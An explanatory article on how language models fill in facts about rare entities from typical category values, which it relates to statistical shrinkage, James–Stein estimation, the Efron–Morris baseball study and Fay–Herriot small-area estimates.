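# How language models fill in facts about rare entities from what is typical of their category

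## What does it mean to fill in a rare entity from its category?

People use large language models to look up facts, such as where a composer was born or which sea a river runs into. When the subject is obscure, the model may have had almost nothing to learn from, but it can still answer by relying on what is typical of the subject's category. A composer with an Italian name probably came from Italy, and a river in northern Siberia probably runs into the Arctic Ocean.

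Statisticians have studied this way of estimating since the 1950s. It improves estimates overall, but it is known to fail when it relies too heavily on the group, because the estimate then loses whatever was unusual about the individual. The same failure may cause many of the false statements that language models make about little-known people, places and things.

### What a model learns from

Training starts from a huge collection of text, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, and nudges the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the actual token would have scored a little higher. Take the sentence "Dante was born in Florence". If the model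 gives "Florence" a probability of 0.1 after the first four words, the penalty is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. At a probability of 0.9 the penalty would be only about 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in turn gives the model's probability for a whole passage:

p(w₁, …, w_N) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_N | w₁, …, w_{N−1})

This first stage of training, called pretraining, does not separate facts from other regularities of language. A model learns facts because they improve its predictions. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) tested models for this knowledge. They wrote facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), blanked out the object in a sentence expressing the fact, and checked how highly the model ranked the right word. In a second stage, post-training, developers refine the model, often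 hoping to reduce its false statements.

An entity is a particular person, place, organisation, work or event, as distinct from the words that refer to it. This distinction matters when counting mentions of an entity, because "Buffalo" can mean a city in New York State or its football team, and "the team" can also mean the Buffalo Bills. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, worked out which entities such mentions refer to across all of English Wikipedia. An attribute is a property for which each entity of a kind has its own value. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, gave the invented people in their training experiments six attributes: birth place, birth date, university, major, company and current location.

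Writers return to the same entities again and again. OLMo 2 is a family of models whose developers published the training text. In it "China" occurs 441 million times and "Luxembourg" 6.8 million times, according to Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. Luxembourg is still famous by any ordinary standard. The pattern is Zipfian, meaning that a few entities take up a large part of all mentions while the great majority get very few. The Wikipedia counts show how far down it goes. Gottesman and colleagues grouped entities by the number of hyperlinks leading to them:

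| Hyperlinks to the entity | Number of entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 993,000 | 23% |
| 2 to 10 | 2.2 million | 51% |
| 11 to 100 | 967,000 | 22% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 141,000 | 3% |
| More than 1,000 | 13,000 | 0.3% |

About three quarters of these entities have ten links or fewer. Links undercount mentions, since Wikipedia's style guide asks editors to link only the first mention in an article, but that probably changes the scale of the distribution more than its shape. The count also includes only entities that somebody thought worth linking, and most people, streams and small firms are not in Wikipedia at all.

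Training on a different collection of text would not help much, because facts that are scarce in one collection tend to be scarce in others. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, took a set of trivia questions and counted the documents in each of five collections that mention both a question's subject and its answer. The rank correlations of these counts between collections ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order.

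A rare entity, also called a long-tail entity, is one that a model's training text mentions only a few times or never. Most developers keep their training text private, so researchers often estimate mention counts from a popularity proxy, such as Wikipedia page views. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, checked page views against mention counts in 7.4 trillion tokens of published training text. Across 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products, the two had an average rank correlation of about 0.76. Among the 200 least-mentioned entities of each type, the correlation was only 0.10. Some drop is normal in any narrow slice, but the correlation among the 200 most-mentioned was still 0.41. Page views can therefore help separate rare entities from famous ones, but they are nearly useless for ranking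 rare entities by how often they are mentioned.

### Wrong answers, confidence and silence

A hallucination is a fluent, plausible and false statement by a model. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

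The instruction was an invitation to abstain, which means declining to give a specific answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". A model that always abstained would never hallucinate, but it would be useless, so it matters when a model abstains. That depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct.

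### The man with the Italian name

In *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, the statistician Bradley Efron (2010) distinguishes direct evidence, which is information about the individual case, from indirect evidence, which is information about other cases of the same kind.

Suppose a language model is asked where a little-known man with an Italian name was born. A sentence in the training text giving his birthplace would be direct evidence. Without one, the text still gives the birthplaces of thousands of other people with Italian names. Say 80% of them were born in Italy, 7% in the United States, 5% in Argentina and the rest elsewhere (the figures are invented). This distribution is the category prior, which is the spread of an attribute's values across a category before anything is known about the individual. The best single guess from it is Italy.

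Guessing a fact about a rare entity from its category is sensible and often right. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, defend it with the example of the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was born in Rome. They argue that if a model's training text did not give his birthplace, a good model should predict Rome from the link between his name and Italy.

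But that answer doesn't draw on any knowledge of Fermi. It would be the same for any other man with an equally Italian name. A model that answered "Italy" with 80% confidence for every such man would be perfectly calibrated on the invented figures above, even if it had learned no facts about any of them.

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) reports that BERT, an early language model, correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. The second answer makes the first less impressive, because BERT may have guessed both from the names.

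The Ceccaldi example also shows that someone or something has to choose the category. He is both a French film actor and a person with an Italian-sounding name, and these categories suggest different languages. The group used as indirect evidence is called the reference class, and a model's reference class isn't written down anywhere.

Elazar and colleagues defend guessing only for facts that are missing from the training text. When the text contains the fact, a model that guesses from the entity's name is not using the better evidence.

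### Harry Shearer's biography

A real case is messier. In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes a short biography of the actor Harry Shearer generated by Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Shearer sent it to him around May 2025.

The biography was right that Shearer voices many characters in *The Simpsons* and played the bassist in the mock documentary *This Is Spinal Tap*. But it called him British, although he was born and raised in Los Angeles. It named the bassist David Stanhill instead of Derek Smalls, and neither Marcus nor Shearer has heard of a David Stanhill. It connected Shearer with *Jaws*, which he had nothing to do with. Marcus also complains that it left out Shearer's work as co-writer of *Spinal Tap*, as a writer and performer on *Saturday Night Live*, and as director of a documentary about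 Hurricane Katrina.

According to Marcus, the model fills in a template, roughly "this person is a [nationality] [profession], known for [something]". Many entertainers, actors, comedians and musicians are British, so the words for those occupations often appear near the word "British", which leads the model to produce it. On this account, the biography replaced the man's own nationality with one common in his line of work.

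Marcus did not test this conjecture. The word "British" may have a more direct source. Spinal Tap is a fictional English rock band and Derek Smalls is an Englishman, so the system may have given the character's nationality to the actor. AI Overviews also draws on web pages that it retrieves, and an inaccurate page could have contributed to the error. It is also not obvious that the typical voice actor in an American cartoon is British, unless the category is defined broadly.

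Shearer is also not a rare entity. He has a Wikipedia page, and Marcus notes that most of what the biography got wrong or left out is on the first screen of that page. If the model did rely on his category, it did so despite plenty of direct evidence, which is a worse mistake than guessing about a stranger with an Italian name.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

In statistics, shrinkage means moving an individual estimate toward the group's average or typical value. The less reliable the individual's own data, the further the estimate should move. Done well, shrinkage improves the estimates, and statisticians call this borrowing strength from similar cases. Over-shrinkage means giving direct evidence less weight than its reliability warrants. Efron describes a star baseball player whose estimated batting ability comes out too low because he is "learning too much from the experience of others",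 most of them lesser hitters.

The hypothesis is that many false statements language models make about rare entities are over-shrinkage, meaning that the training text contained some direct evidence about the entity, but the model gave it too little weight and answered too close to the category prior. If so, the errors should lean toward what is typical of the category instead of scattering.

Parts of this idea have appeared in earlier work. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue that for a rare fact, a model can often get a lower training penalty by predicting something generic than by predicting the truth. In their example, the model predicts that a particular person born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant.

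Not every wrong guess from the category is over-shrinkage, though. If the training text contains nothing about the individual, direct evidence should get zero weight, and the category provides the best available estimate. If that estimate is false and the model states it without hedging, the answer is still a hallucination, but the model's mistake was leaving out a "probably" rather than relying too heavily on the category.

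Three other explanations compete with over-shrinkage:

- The model confuses the entity with a more famous neighbour, and the answer is true of the neighbour.
- The model makes an arbitrary guess, with no pattern in it.
- Training stored the fact, and the model fails to retrieve it when asked.

Confusing an entity with a neighbour can produce very odd statements. One model said that Gary Marcus had a pet chicken called Henrietta, and he suspects it confused him with Gary Oswalt, who illustrated a book with Henrietta in the title. Oswalt is not especially famous, but fame can also affect a model's answers. Chan and colleagues trained small models to say which of two entities is larger, and early in training the models tended to pick whichever one the text had mentioned more often, a rule that would favour France over Brazil even though Brazil is larger.

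The three birthdays given for Kalai look like arbitrary guesses, since birthdays are spread almost evenly over the year and no date is typical. Other cases mix arbitrary guessing with what is typical of the category. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, they got three different wrong titles, one of them "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". All three sound like computer science theses, so the category seems to have determined the kind of title, while the particular title was arbitrary. "David Stanhill" could have arisen the same way, as a plausible name for a film character.

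A model can fail to recall a fact it has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but could not reliably answer ordinary questions about 25 to 33% of them without first writing out their reasoning. In such leading models, storage rates for popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points, while recall rates often differed by more than 25 points.

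## How does borrowing strength improve estimates, and whom does it hurt?

Shrinkage needs a rule for how far to move each estimate toward the group. Statisticians have an exact rule for a simple case, in which the unknown is a number and both the values within the category and the noise in the data follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). Most of what people ask language models, such as where someone was born, is not a number, so the rule does not carry over directly. But the simple case still shows how much weight to give direct evidence, and whose estimates get worse when that weight is the same for every case.

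### One river and its region

Suppose a geographer wants the length of an obscure river. Rivers in its region have an average length of M = 100 km and a standard deviation of 40 km, so about two thirds of them are between 60 and 140 km long. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is A = 1,600. This distribution is the category prior. The direct evidence is a single report that the river is z = 180 km long, and reports of this kind miss the true length by a random amount with variance s². (These are made-up figures.)

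Write θ for the true length. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible θ after the report is proportional to its probability under the prior, times the probability of getting this report if θ is the truth:

p(θ | z) ∝ exp(−(θ − M)²/2A) × exp(−(z − θ)²/2s²)

The combined exponent is quadratic in θ, so the result is another normal distribution, and its mean is at its peak. At the peak the derivative of the exponent is zero, which means that

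(θ − M)/A = (z − θ)/s²

Solving for θ gives the estimate with the smallest expected squared error:

estimate = M + w(z − M), where w = A/(A + s²)

Here w is the weight on direct evidence. It depends on how much rivers differ from one another compared with how unreliable the report is. If the reported length of 180 km is a traveller's guess with a standard deviation of 80 km, then w = 1,600/(1,600 + 6,400) = 0.2, and the estimate is 100 + 0.2 × 80 = 116 km. If the same length comes from a survey with a standard deviation of 20 km, then w = 1,600/(1,600 + 400) = 0.8, and the estimate is 164 km.

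Additional independent reports also raise the weight. Averaging sixteen independent guesses divides their standard deviation by four, from 80 to 20 km, so the average gets the same weight as the survey. Sixteen copies of one traveller's guess would still have a weight of only 0.2. With no report at all, w is zero and the best estimate is the regional average, much like answering "Italy" for a man with an Italian name and no recorded birthplace. Over-shrinkage would mean giving the survey only the weight of a single guess, which would produce an estimate of 116 km instead of 164 km.

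Averaged over all the rivers in the region, the squared error is s² for the raw report and w × s² for the shrunken estimate. Borrowing strength therefore helps most where direct evidence is weakest, removing 80% of the squared error when the evidence is a guess but only 20% when it is a survey.

For a single river of true length θ, though, the expected squared error of the shrunken estimate is

w²s² + (1 − w)²(θ − M)²

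The first term is the noise that remains after shrinkage. The second is the error from pulling the guess toward the average, and it grows without limit as the river's true length gets further from that average. For the traveller's guess, shrinkage has a smaller typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) than the raw guess for any river whose true length is within 98 km of the average, which covers almost 99% of them. But for a river that is 300 km long, the typical error with shrinkage is about 161 km, twice that of the raw guess.

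### Learning the weight from the other cases

The formula requires M and A, which are usually unknown, so empirical Bayes estimates them from the parallel cases. Suppose there are N rivers with one report each, and every report has the same known noise variance, s². The average of the reports, z̄, estimates M. The reports vary both because the rivers differ and because of noise, so their variance should be about A + s². A variance larger than s² is therefore evidence that the rivers themselves differ.

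The James–Stein estimator turns this into a weight:

w = 1 − (N − 3)s²/S, where S = Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²

It then estimates each case as z̄ + w(zᵢ − z̄). If the reports vary about as much as noise alone would make them, w is close to zero and every estimate ends up near the average. As the variation grows well beyond that, w approaches one and the estimates stay close to the reports. Bradley Efron's textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* calculates how much the expected error increases when A has to be learned from the data. With ten cases, a known M, and true values that vary as much as the noise, it is only 20% higher than if the statistician had known A.

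The results so far depend on the true values coming from a normal distribution. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein proved that, even without this assumption, the estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the raw observations whatever the true values are, as long as there are at least four cases. Three cases are enough if the statistician chooses the point to shrink toward before seeing the data.

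The proof is short for the version that shrinks toward zero with s² = 1. Each estimate is then (1 − (N − 2)/S)zᵢ, with S = Σzᵢ². Expanding the total squared error gives

Σ(zᵢ − θᵢ)² − 2(N − 2) × Σzᵢ(zᵢ − θᵢ)/S + (N − 2)²/S

The first term is the error of the raw observations, and its expected value is N. For the middle term, integration by parts with the normal density shows that Σzᵢ(zᵢ − θᵢ)/S has the same expected value as (N − 2)/S. Putting these together, the expected total is

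N − (N − 2)² × E[1/S]

where E means the expected value. S is always positive, so with three or more cases the total is always below N. If the true values are scattered far from zero, S is large and the gain is tiny, but there is always some gain.

The result is less strange given that noise spreads observations out. On average they are further from the centre than the true values are, so pulling them in a little should help. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, describe this as a trade between bias and variance: tying the estimates to a common point biases each of them but makes them vary less with the noise, and the drop in variance outweighs the added bias in the total error.

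### Eighteen baseball players

The best-known demonstration is in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975). Efron and Morris used 18 major-league players' first 45 turns at bat in 1970 to predict their batting averages (hits divided by official turns at bat) for the rest of the season. One player was Roberto Clemente, the star whose ability is underestimated in Efron's complaint about learning too much from others. They included him deliberately because they expected an unusually good hitter to be a difficult test for the method. The other 17 were all the players the *New York Times* listed with 45 turns at bat on either of two dates.

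Forty-five turns are not many. Luck alone gives an average over 45 turns a standard deviation of about .066, so a .265 hitter could easily start the season at .200 or .330. The James–Stein weight comes out at only about 0.2, the same as for the traveller's guess. These are some of the results in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*:

| Player | First 45 turns | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
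|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .294 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .289 | .298 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .280 | .222 |
| Santo | .244 | .261 | .269 |
| Munson | .178 | .247 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .242 | .200 |
| Average of all 18 | .265 | .265 | .265 |

The total squared error of the shrunken estimates was 0.28 times that of the raw averages. In the original analysis, Efron and Morris first rescaled the averages to even out the noise. The shrunken estimate was then closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players.

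Most of this gain came from the group average. Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, found that predicting .265 for every player gave a squared error only 13% higher than the James–Stein estimates, compared with 250% higher for the raw averages. This somewhat overstates how well the group average predicts, since the 18 players happened to average .265 in both parts of the season. Still, someone judging the predictions by total error alone would barely notice whether the forecaster had used data on individual players.

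Clemente is the standard example of somebody whom shrinkage hurts, but his shrunken estimate was about as inaccurate as his early average. The early average was too high by .054, and the shrunken estimate was too low by .052. (In the original analysis his estimate was .290, slightly worse than the raw average.) A much better estimate was available between the two. In hindsight, a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.2 would have given the correct figure of .346. There was also direct evidence beyond the 45 turns, because Clemente had been an exceptional hitter in earlier seasons. The estimator did not use that record, although it was why Efron and Morris had put him in the sample.

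A simulation in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* shows the harm more clearly. It uses ten true values, nine between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4.00. In each of a thousand rounds, the computer added noise with a variance of 1 and applied the James–Stein estimator, shrinking the noisy values toward zero. This reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 but raised the outlier's error from 1.08 to 2.04. The combined error for the other nine fell by about a third, from 9.04 to 6.09, and estimates for the values closest to zero improved the most.

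The damage to one case can be much worse than that. According to Efron and Morris, the expected squared error of its estimate can reach about N/4 times that of the raw observation, so this maximum grows with the group. For 18 players, it is 4.6 times. The error is limited only because a very extreme observation inflates S, which reduces the shrinkage for everybody. When M and A are fixed in advance, as in the river example, the error has no limit.

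All 18 players had batted equally often, so they all got the same weight. Entities appear in a model's training text at very different frequencies, so another example from the same article is a closer parallel. Efron and Morris estimated how common the infection toxoplasmosis was in 36 cities in El Salvador, using blood tests from 5,171 people. The number of people tested varied a lot between cities. One city's infection rate was 29% above what its age structure would predict, but with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Its weight was 0.12, so its estimate fell to 3.5% above the prediction. A second city was 21% above the prediction, with a standard deviation of only 4 points. Its weight was 0.90 and its estimate was 19%, which moved it above the first city in the ranking. A single weight for all 36 cities would have shrunk the well-measured rates too much or the poorly measured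 ones too little.

### Protecting the exceptions

Unequal weights would not have helped Clemente, because his 45 turns were as reliable as anybody else's. He stood out because his average was far from the group's. Pericchi and Perez call this the "Clemente problem" and trace it to the normal prior, which shrinks the gap between each player and the average by the same fraction, however wide the gap is. A larger A would reduce the shrinkage for everybody, including the ordinary players whom shrinkage helps.

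Efron and Morris introduced the oldest fix, the limited translation estimator, in the early 1970s. It follows the James–Stein estimate but never moves more than a set distance from the player's own average. With a limit of one standard deviation of the noise, .066, Clemente's estimate is .334 instead of .294. According to *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, this loses only about a tenth of the overall improvement. A stricter limit loses a fifth of the expected improvement, but Efron and Morris calculate that it cuts the worst possible error for any one player from 4.6 times that of the raw average to about 1.5 times.

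Limiting shrinkage also works when each case has several measurements. Ghosh, Papageorgiou and Forrester (2009), in *Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators*, applied the limit to the long-term intake of several vitamins in people with HIV. With ordinary shrinkage, a person's expected squared error rises in proportion to their squared distance from the group mean, but with the limit it levels off.

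Koenker and Gu (2026), in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, derive almost the same rule by minimising the average error subject to a ceiling on the expected error for any possible true value. If the prior is normal, one version gives exactly the limited translation rule, which shrinks observations proportionally in the middle and shifts them by a constant amount further out. They also simulated the case where the normal prior is correct and the ceiling's protection is unnecessary. Light protection raised the average squared error from 0.50 to 0.53 and heavy protection raised it to 0.68, compared with 1.00 for the raw observations.

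Pericchi and Perez change the prior instead. A normal distribution has light tails, so it treats cases far from the average as practically impossible. Suppose the survey with the 20 km error had put the river at 400 km, seven and a half standard deviations above the regional average. The normal formula still pulls the estimate down to 340 km, a shift of 60 km, or three times the survey's typical error. Heavy-tailed priors allow for occasional extreme cases. With a double exponential prior, which has the same middle half as the normal one but heavier tails, the estimate is about 390 km, and the pull stays near 10 km however extreme the report is. A Cauchy prior has even heavier tails and gives an estimate of about 397 km. Its pull shrinks toward zero as the report gets further from the average, so the estimator in effect discards the prior.

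The double exponential prior moved Clemente's estimate only modestly, from .290 to .304, and the Cauchy prior moved it to .314. His early average was only about two standard deviations of noise above the group's, which is too small a gap for the prior's influence to disappear. The Cauchy version also lowered the total squared error for all 18 players by 5%, and two more elaborate versions lowered it by 7%. One of those two left Clemente at .291, so a method can lower the total error without improving the estimate for an exceptional player.

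This is weak evidence for heavy tails in general. It comes from one famous set of 18 players that deliberately included an outlier, and the ordinary normal version did slightly better on two standard scores for comparing statistical models. The argument for heavy tails is stronger than this demonstration. If a category contains a few extreme members, a prior that rules them out will give poor estimates for them even when the evidence is good.

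Any repair that limits shrinkage for exceptional players also limits it for unlucky ones, because 45 turns at bat are too few to tell them apart. Thurman Munson hit .178 in his first 45 turns and .316 afterwards, so his estimate needed as much shrinkage as possible. The limited translation rule instead kept it closer to his poor early average, just as it kept Clemente's closer to his good one. In Efron and Morris's calculation, the rule lowered Munson's estimate from .244 to .233, which made the largest error in the data set even larger. The Cauchy prior also lowered it, from .245 to .238.

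Koenker and Gu show that the remedy sometimes has to be reversed. If the noise has heavy tails, meaning that the data contain an occasional wild error, an extreme observation is more likely to be a mistake, and the best estimator shrinks it more than usual. A report of a 400 km river in a region of short rivers could describe an unusually long river or contain a misprint. Whether to trust it depends on whether such rivers or such misprints are more common, which can't be determined from the report alone.

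### Which others?

*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* notes that learning from the experience of others "always raises the question, 'Which others?'" This is the problem of choosing a reference class, and it affects every estimate so far. Clemente's shrunken average would have been higher in a group of star hitters, and the river's estimated length would have been greater in a region of long rivers.

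A measured characteristic, such as age, can sometimes improve an estimate. The same chapter has kidney-function scores for 157 healthy volunteers, which tend to fall with age. The score of a potential donor aged 55 who has not taken the test could be estimated from the only 55-year-old volunteer, who scored −0.01, or from a line fitted to all 157, which gives −1.46 at that age. Most statisticians would prefer the line. Using the other volunteers in this way is an example of what the statistician John Tukey called "borrowing strength". The 55-year-old volunteer's own estimate can combine both sources by shrinking his score toward the line instead of toward the overall average. The James–Stein weight on his score is then about 0.7, and his estimate is about −0.45. The Fay–Herriot model, which statistical agencies use for places with few survey responses, works in a similar way.

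But adjusting for a characteristic may not settle who belongs in the group. Efron (2019), in *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes*, examines brain scans of six dyslexic children and six others. Each of 15,443 locations in the brain has a score for how much the two groups of children differ there. He picked one location, 60 units from the back of the brain, with a score of 2.3 after an adjustment for how scores vary with that distance. Then he estimated the true difference there using five different comparison groups:

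| Distance of the locations used | Number of locations | Estimated difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 15,443 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| 40 to 80 | 10,462 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| 50 to 70 | 5,249 | 1.15 | 0.05 |
| 55 to 65 | 2,401 | 1.40 | 0.06 |
| Exactly 60 | 186 | 1.32 | 0.15 |

The estimate more than doubles from the widest group to the narrowest, although the score at the location itself never changes. The standard errors don't reflect this difference. The standard error is smallest when the group includes all the locations, yet that estimate is more than ten standard errors away from the estimate for the narrowest group. Efron adds that the standard errors are too small, because neighbouring locations have related scores. Narrowing the group makes it more relevant but leaves less data to learn from. He concludes that the choice is partly "a scientific question rather than a purely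 statistical one", and he isn't sure that neuroscientists could answer it either.

The data can raise a suspicion that a case is in the wrong group, but even a fairly striking mismatch changes the answer only a little. In another of Efron's examples, an observation of 5 lies above 47 of the 50 cases in its comparison group. He assumes in advance a 5% chance that such a case does not belong and should "opt out". The observation raises that chance to about 9%, and the probability that the true value is above 5 rises from 18% to 21%.

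The James–Stein theorem can't guide the choice of group, because it holds for any group. Vassend and colleagues discuss an example from Efron and Morris that adds the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batting averages. If 40% of a sample of cars are foreign, the estimator pulls that figure down toward the overall average of about 27%. Baseball has no bearing on what people in Chicago drive, but the expected total error still falls. The theorem also holds if the statistician counts domestic cars instead. They make up 60% of the sample, and the estimator pulls that figure down too, so the two estimates add up to less than 100% and at least one of them has moved away from the truth.

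It can hold for both because it concerns only the expected total error over all 19 quantities. That total can fall even if the estimate for any one quantity gets much worse, as the outlier in the simulation showed. Vassend and colleagues point out that pooling can improve every estimate when the true values are close enough together, but we would have to know from another source that they are close.

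Whether total error is the right measure depends on who is using the estimates. Efron simulates 1,500 cases in two separate clusters and finds that pooling them cuts the average squared error by more than 40%. He imagines that one cluster is traffic accidents and the other is flood damage. An insurance actuary planning next year's rates could still use the pooled estimates, since she cares more about the overall error than about errors on individual claims. But nobody would want to use the flood data to judge one particular accident. A person who asks a language model about one obscure river is also asking about a single case.

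## How do statistical agencies estimate places with almost no data?

Government statistical agencies publish figures for individual places, so they need more than a low total error. Most of their surveys are large enough to describe a country or a state, but may reach only a handful of people in a given county. A small area is a place or subgroup with too few survey responses for a reliable estimate of its own. Agencies have used indirect evidence to estimate small areas for about fifty years, so there is a record of what happens when people rely on shrinkage for cases with little data.

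Much of the demand for small-area estimates comes from legislation. Datta and Ghosh (2012) write in *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* that in the early 1990s the US Congress ordered poverty statistics for states, counties and school districts at least every two years. A federal Subcommittee on Small Area Estimation listed some less well-known programs that used indirect estimates, on subjects including soybean acreage, livestock, infant health and dentist visits.

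### Direct, synthetic and composite estimates

Suppose 20% of the people surveyed in a county are poor. That figure is a direct estimate because it uses only the county's own sample. A synthetic estimate is a prediction from covariates, which are characteristics the agency knows for every county, such as the share of tax returns that report low incomes. Analysts fit a regression of poverty on these covariates across many counties, then use it to predict the rate for this one, say 16%. Any other county with the same covariates would also get 16%, just as every man with an equally Italian name would get the same guess about his birthplace.

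Rao (2001) points out in *On Measuring the Quality of Indirect Small Area Estimates* that a synthetic estimate relies on an implicit model. In this model, areas with the same covariates have the same poverty rate. A composite estimate drops this assumption and combines the synthetic estimate with the direct one.

In 1979 Robert Fay and Roger Herriot of the US Census Bureau published what became the standard way to choose the weights. Their model has two parts. In area i the survey gives yᵢ, which differs from the true value θᵢ by sampling error with variance Dᵢ. The true value in turn differs from the regression prediction mᵢ by an amount vᵢ, the area effect, which has variance A across areas. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate is

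estimate = mᵢ + w(yᵢ − mᵢ), where w = A/(A + Dᵢ)

This is the river formula, except that a prediction tailored to the area replaces the regional average and each area has its own noise variance.

Say A = 4, so true poverty rates typically differ from their predictions by 2 percentage points. If the county's survey figure also has a standard error of 2 points, then D = 4, w = 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5, and the composite estimate is 18%. If a much smaller sample raises the standard error to 6 points, then D = 36, w = 4/(4 + 36) = 0.1, and the estimate is 16.4%. If the county has no respondents, w = 0 and the estimate is the purely synthetic 16%. This used to be common in American poverty statistics because the household survey behind them, the Current Population Survey, had no sample in many counties, as Rao notes in a later article.

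Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, explain that when noise variances differ a lot, an estimator must shrink noisy observations less than accurate ones to keep the James–Stein guarantee of lower total error whatever the true values are. Fay and Herriot's method shrinks noisier figures more, so it gives up that guarantee. Its weights are right if the area effects come from a common distribution, an assumption that can be false.

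The weights also depend on two variances that nobody observes. To estimate A, Fay and Herriot looked for the value that satisfies

Σ(yᵢ − mᵢ)²/(A + Dᵢ) = N − p

where N is the number of areas and p the number of regression coefficients. Each squared gap should average about A + Dᵢ, so each term should average about one. Sometimes the gaps are no bigger than sampling noise alone would produce. The equation then has no positive solution, analysts set A to zero, and every weight becomes zero. Even a county with thousands of respondents gets the synthetic estimate. Unless the covariates predict poverty perfectly, this is over-shrinkage, and it comes from underestimating how much the areas differ.

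Overestimating the noise has the same effect. The formula treats Dᵢ as known, but it is estimated from the same few respondents. *Simulation-based Calibration of Uncertainty Intervals under Approximate Bayesian Estimation* (2024), which applies the model to monthly changes in US employment, describes the usual fix of smoothing the noisy variance estimates before using them, often with a formula fitted across many survey figures. A smoothed value can be badly wrong for a particular area. If it puts D at 36 in a county where the true figure is 4, the county's own data get a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5.

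### The incomes of small places

Fay and Herriot needed income figures for a 1972 law that shared federal revenue with state and local governments partly on the basis of income per person. The Census Bureau's *Population and Per Capita Income Estimates, 1969-1975* covers more than 39,000 governments, many of them in places with fewer than 1,000 people. The 1970 census had collected income data from only about a fifth of households, so the sample estimate had a standard error of about 13% for a place of 500 people and 30% for a place of 100. For places under 500, the Bureau had been using the average of the surrounding county instead.

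Fay and Herriot replaced this all-or-nothing rule with a weighted average of the sample estimate and a prediction. They predicted the logarithm of a place's income per person from the county's income, local housing values, and incomes on federal tax returns. On the logarithmic scale, the sampling variance was about 9 divided by the population, or 0.09 for a place of 100 people and 0.018 for a place of 500. If true incomes typically differed from the prediction by about 20% (a variance of A = 0.04, an invented figure), the sample estimate would get a weight of 0.31 in the smaller place and 0.69 in the larger.

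They then kept every estimate within one standard error of the place's own sample figure, taking the idea of a limit from Efron and Morris's limited translation estimator.

The Bureau later carried out complete censuses in some of these places, so Fay and Herriot could check their method against the results. In places with fewer than 500 people, the sample figures were off by 28.6% on average, the county averages by 31.6% and the new estimates by 22.0%. The method was a clear improvement, but an average error of 22% is still large when money depends on the figure. The check covered only a couple of dozen places, too few to show how well the method worked for unusual ones.

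### Why maps of good estimates look too smooth

Shrunken estimates, taken together, can also understate how much places differ. Morris and Lysy take the results of bypass surgery at ten New York hospitals in 1992, scaled so that each hospital's noise has a variance of 1 and the state average is about zero. The best hospital scored 2.05 and the worst −2.15. The James–Stein weight is 0.31, which shrinks these scores to 0.64 and −0.67. Morris and Lysy estimate that shrinkage cuts the expected total squared error from 10 to about 4.5. But a patient comparing the shrunken scores would see ten hospitals of fairly similar quality and might wrongly conclude that the choice hardly matters.

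Composite estimates are too close together even if every weight is exactly right. Direct estimates vary around the prediction with variance A + D, where A is the variance of the true values and D is the variance of the noise. The composite multiplies each direct estimate's gap from the prediction by w, which reduces the variance to w²(A + D) = wA. At w = 0.5, the composite estimates therefore have half the variance of the true values. This happens because each composite estimate is the average of all the values the area might have, given the data, and averaging leaves out the variation that the data can't determine.

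This matters most for counting extremes. Suppose 1,000 counties all have a predicted poverty rate of 16%, with A = D = 4 in each, and an official wants to know how many have a rate above 20%. These are the expected counts:

| Figures used | Variance | Counties above 20% |
|---|---|---|
| True rates | 4 | 23 |
| Direct estimates | 8 | 79 |
| Composite estimates | 2 | 2 |

Poverty rates vary more between counties in the direct estimates than they do in reality, and less in the composite estimates. With smaller samples (D = 36), 264 counties would have direct estimates above 20%. None would have a composite estimate that high, and a map of the composites would be almost a single colour.

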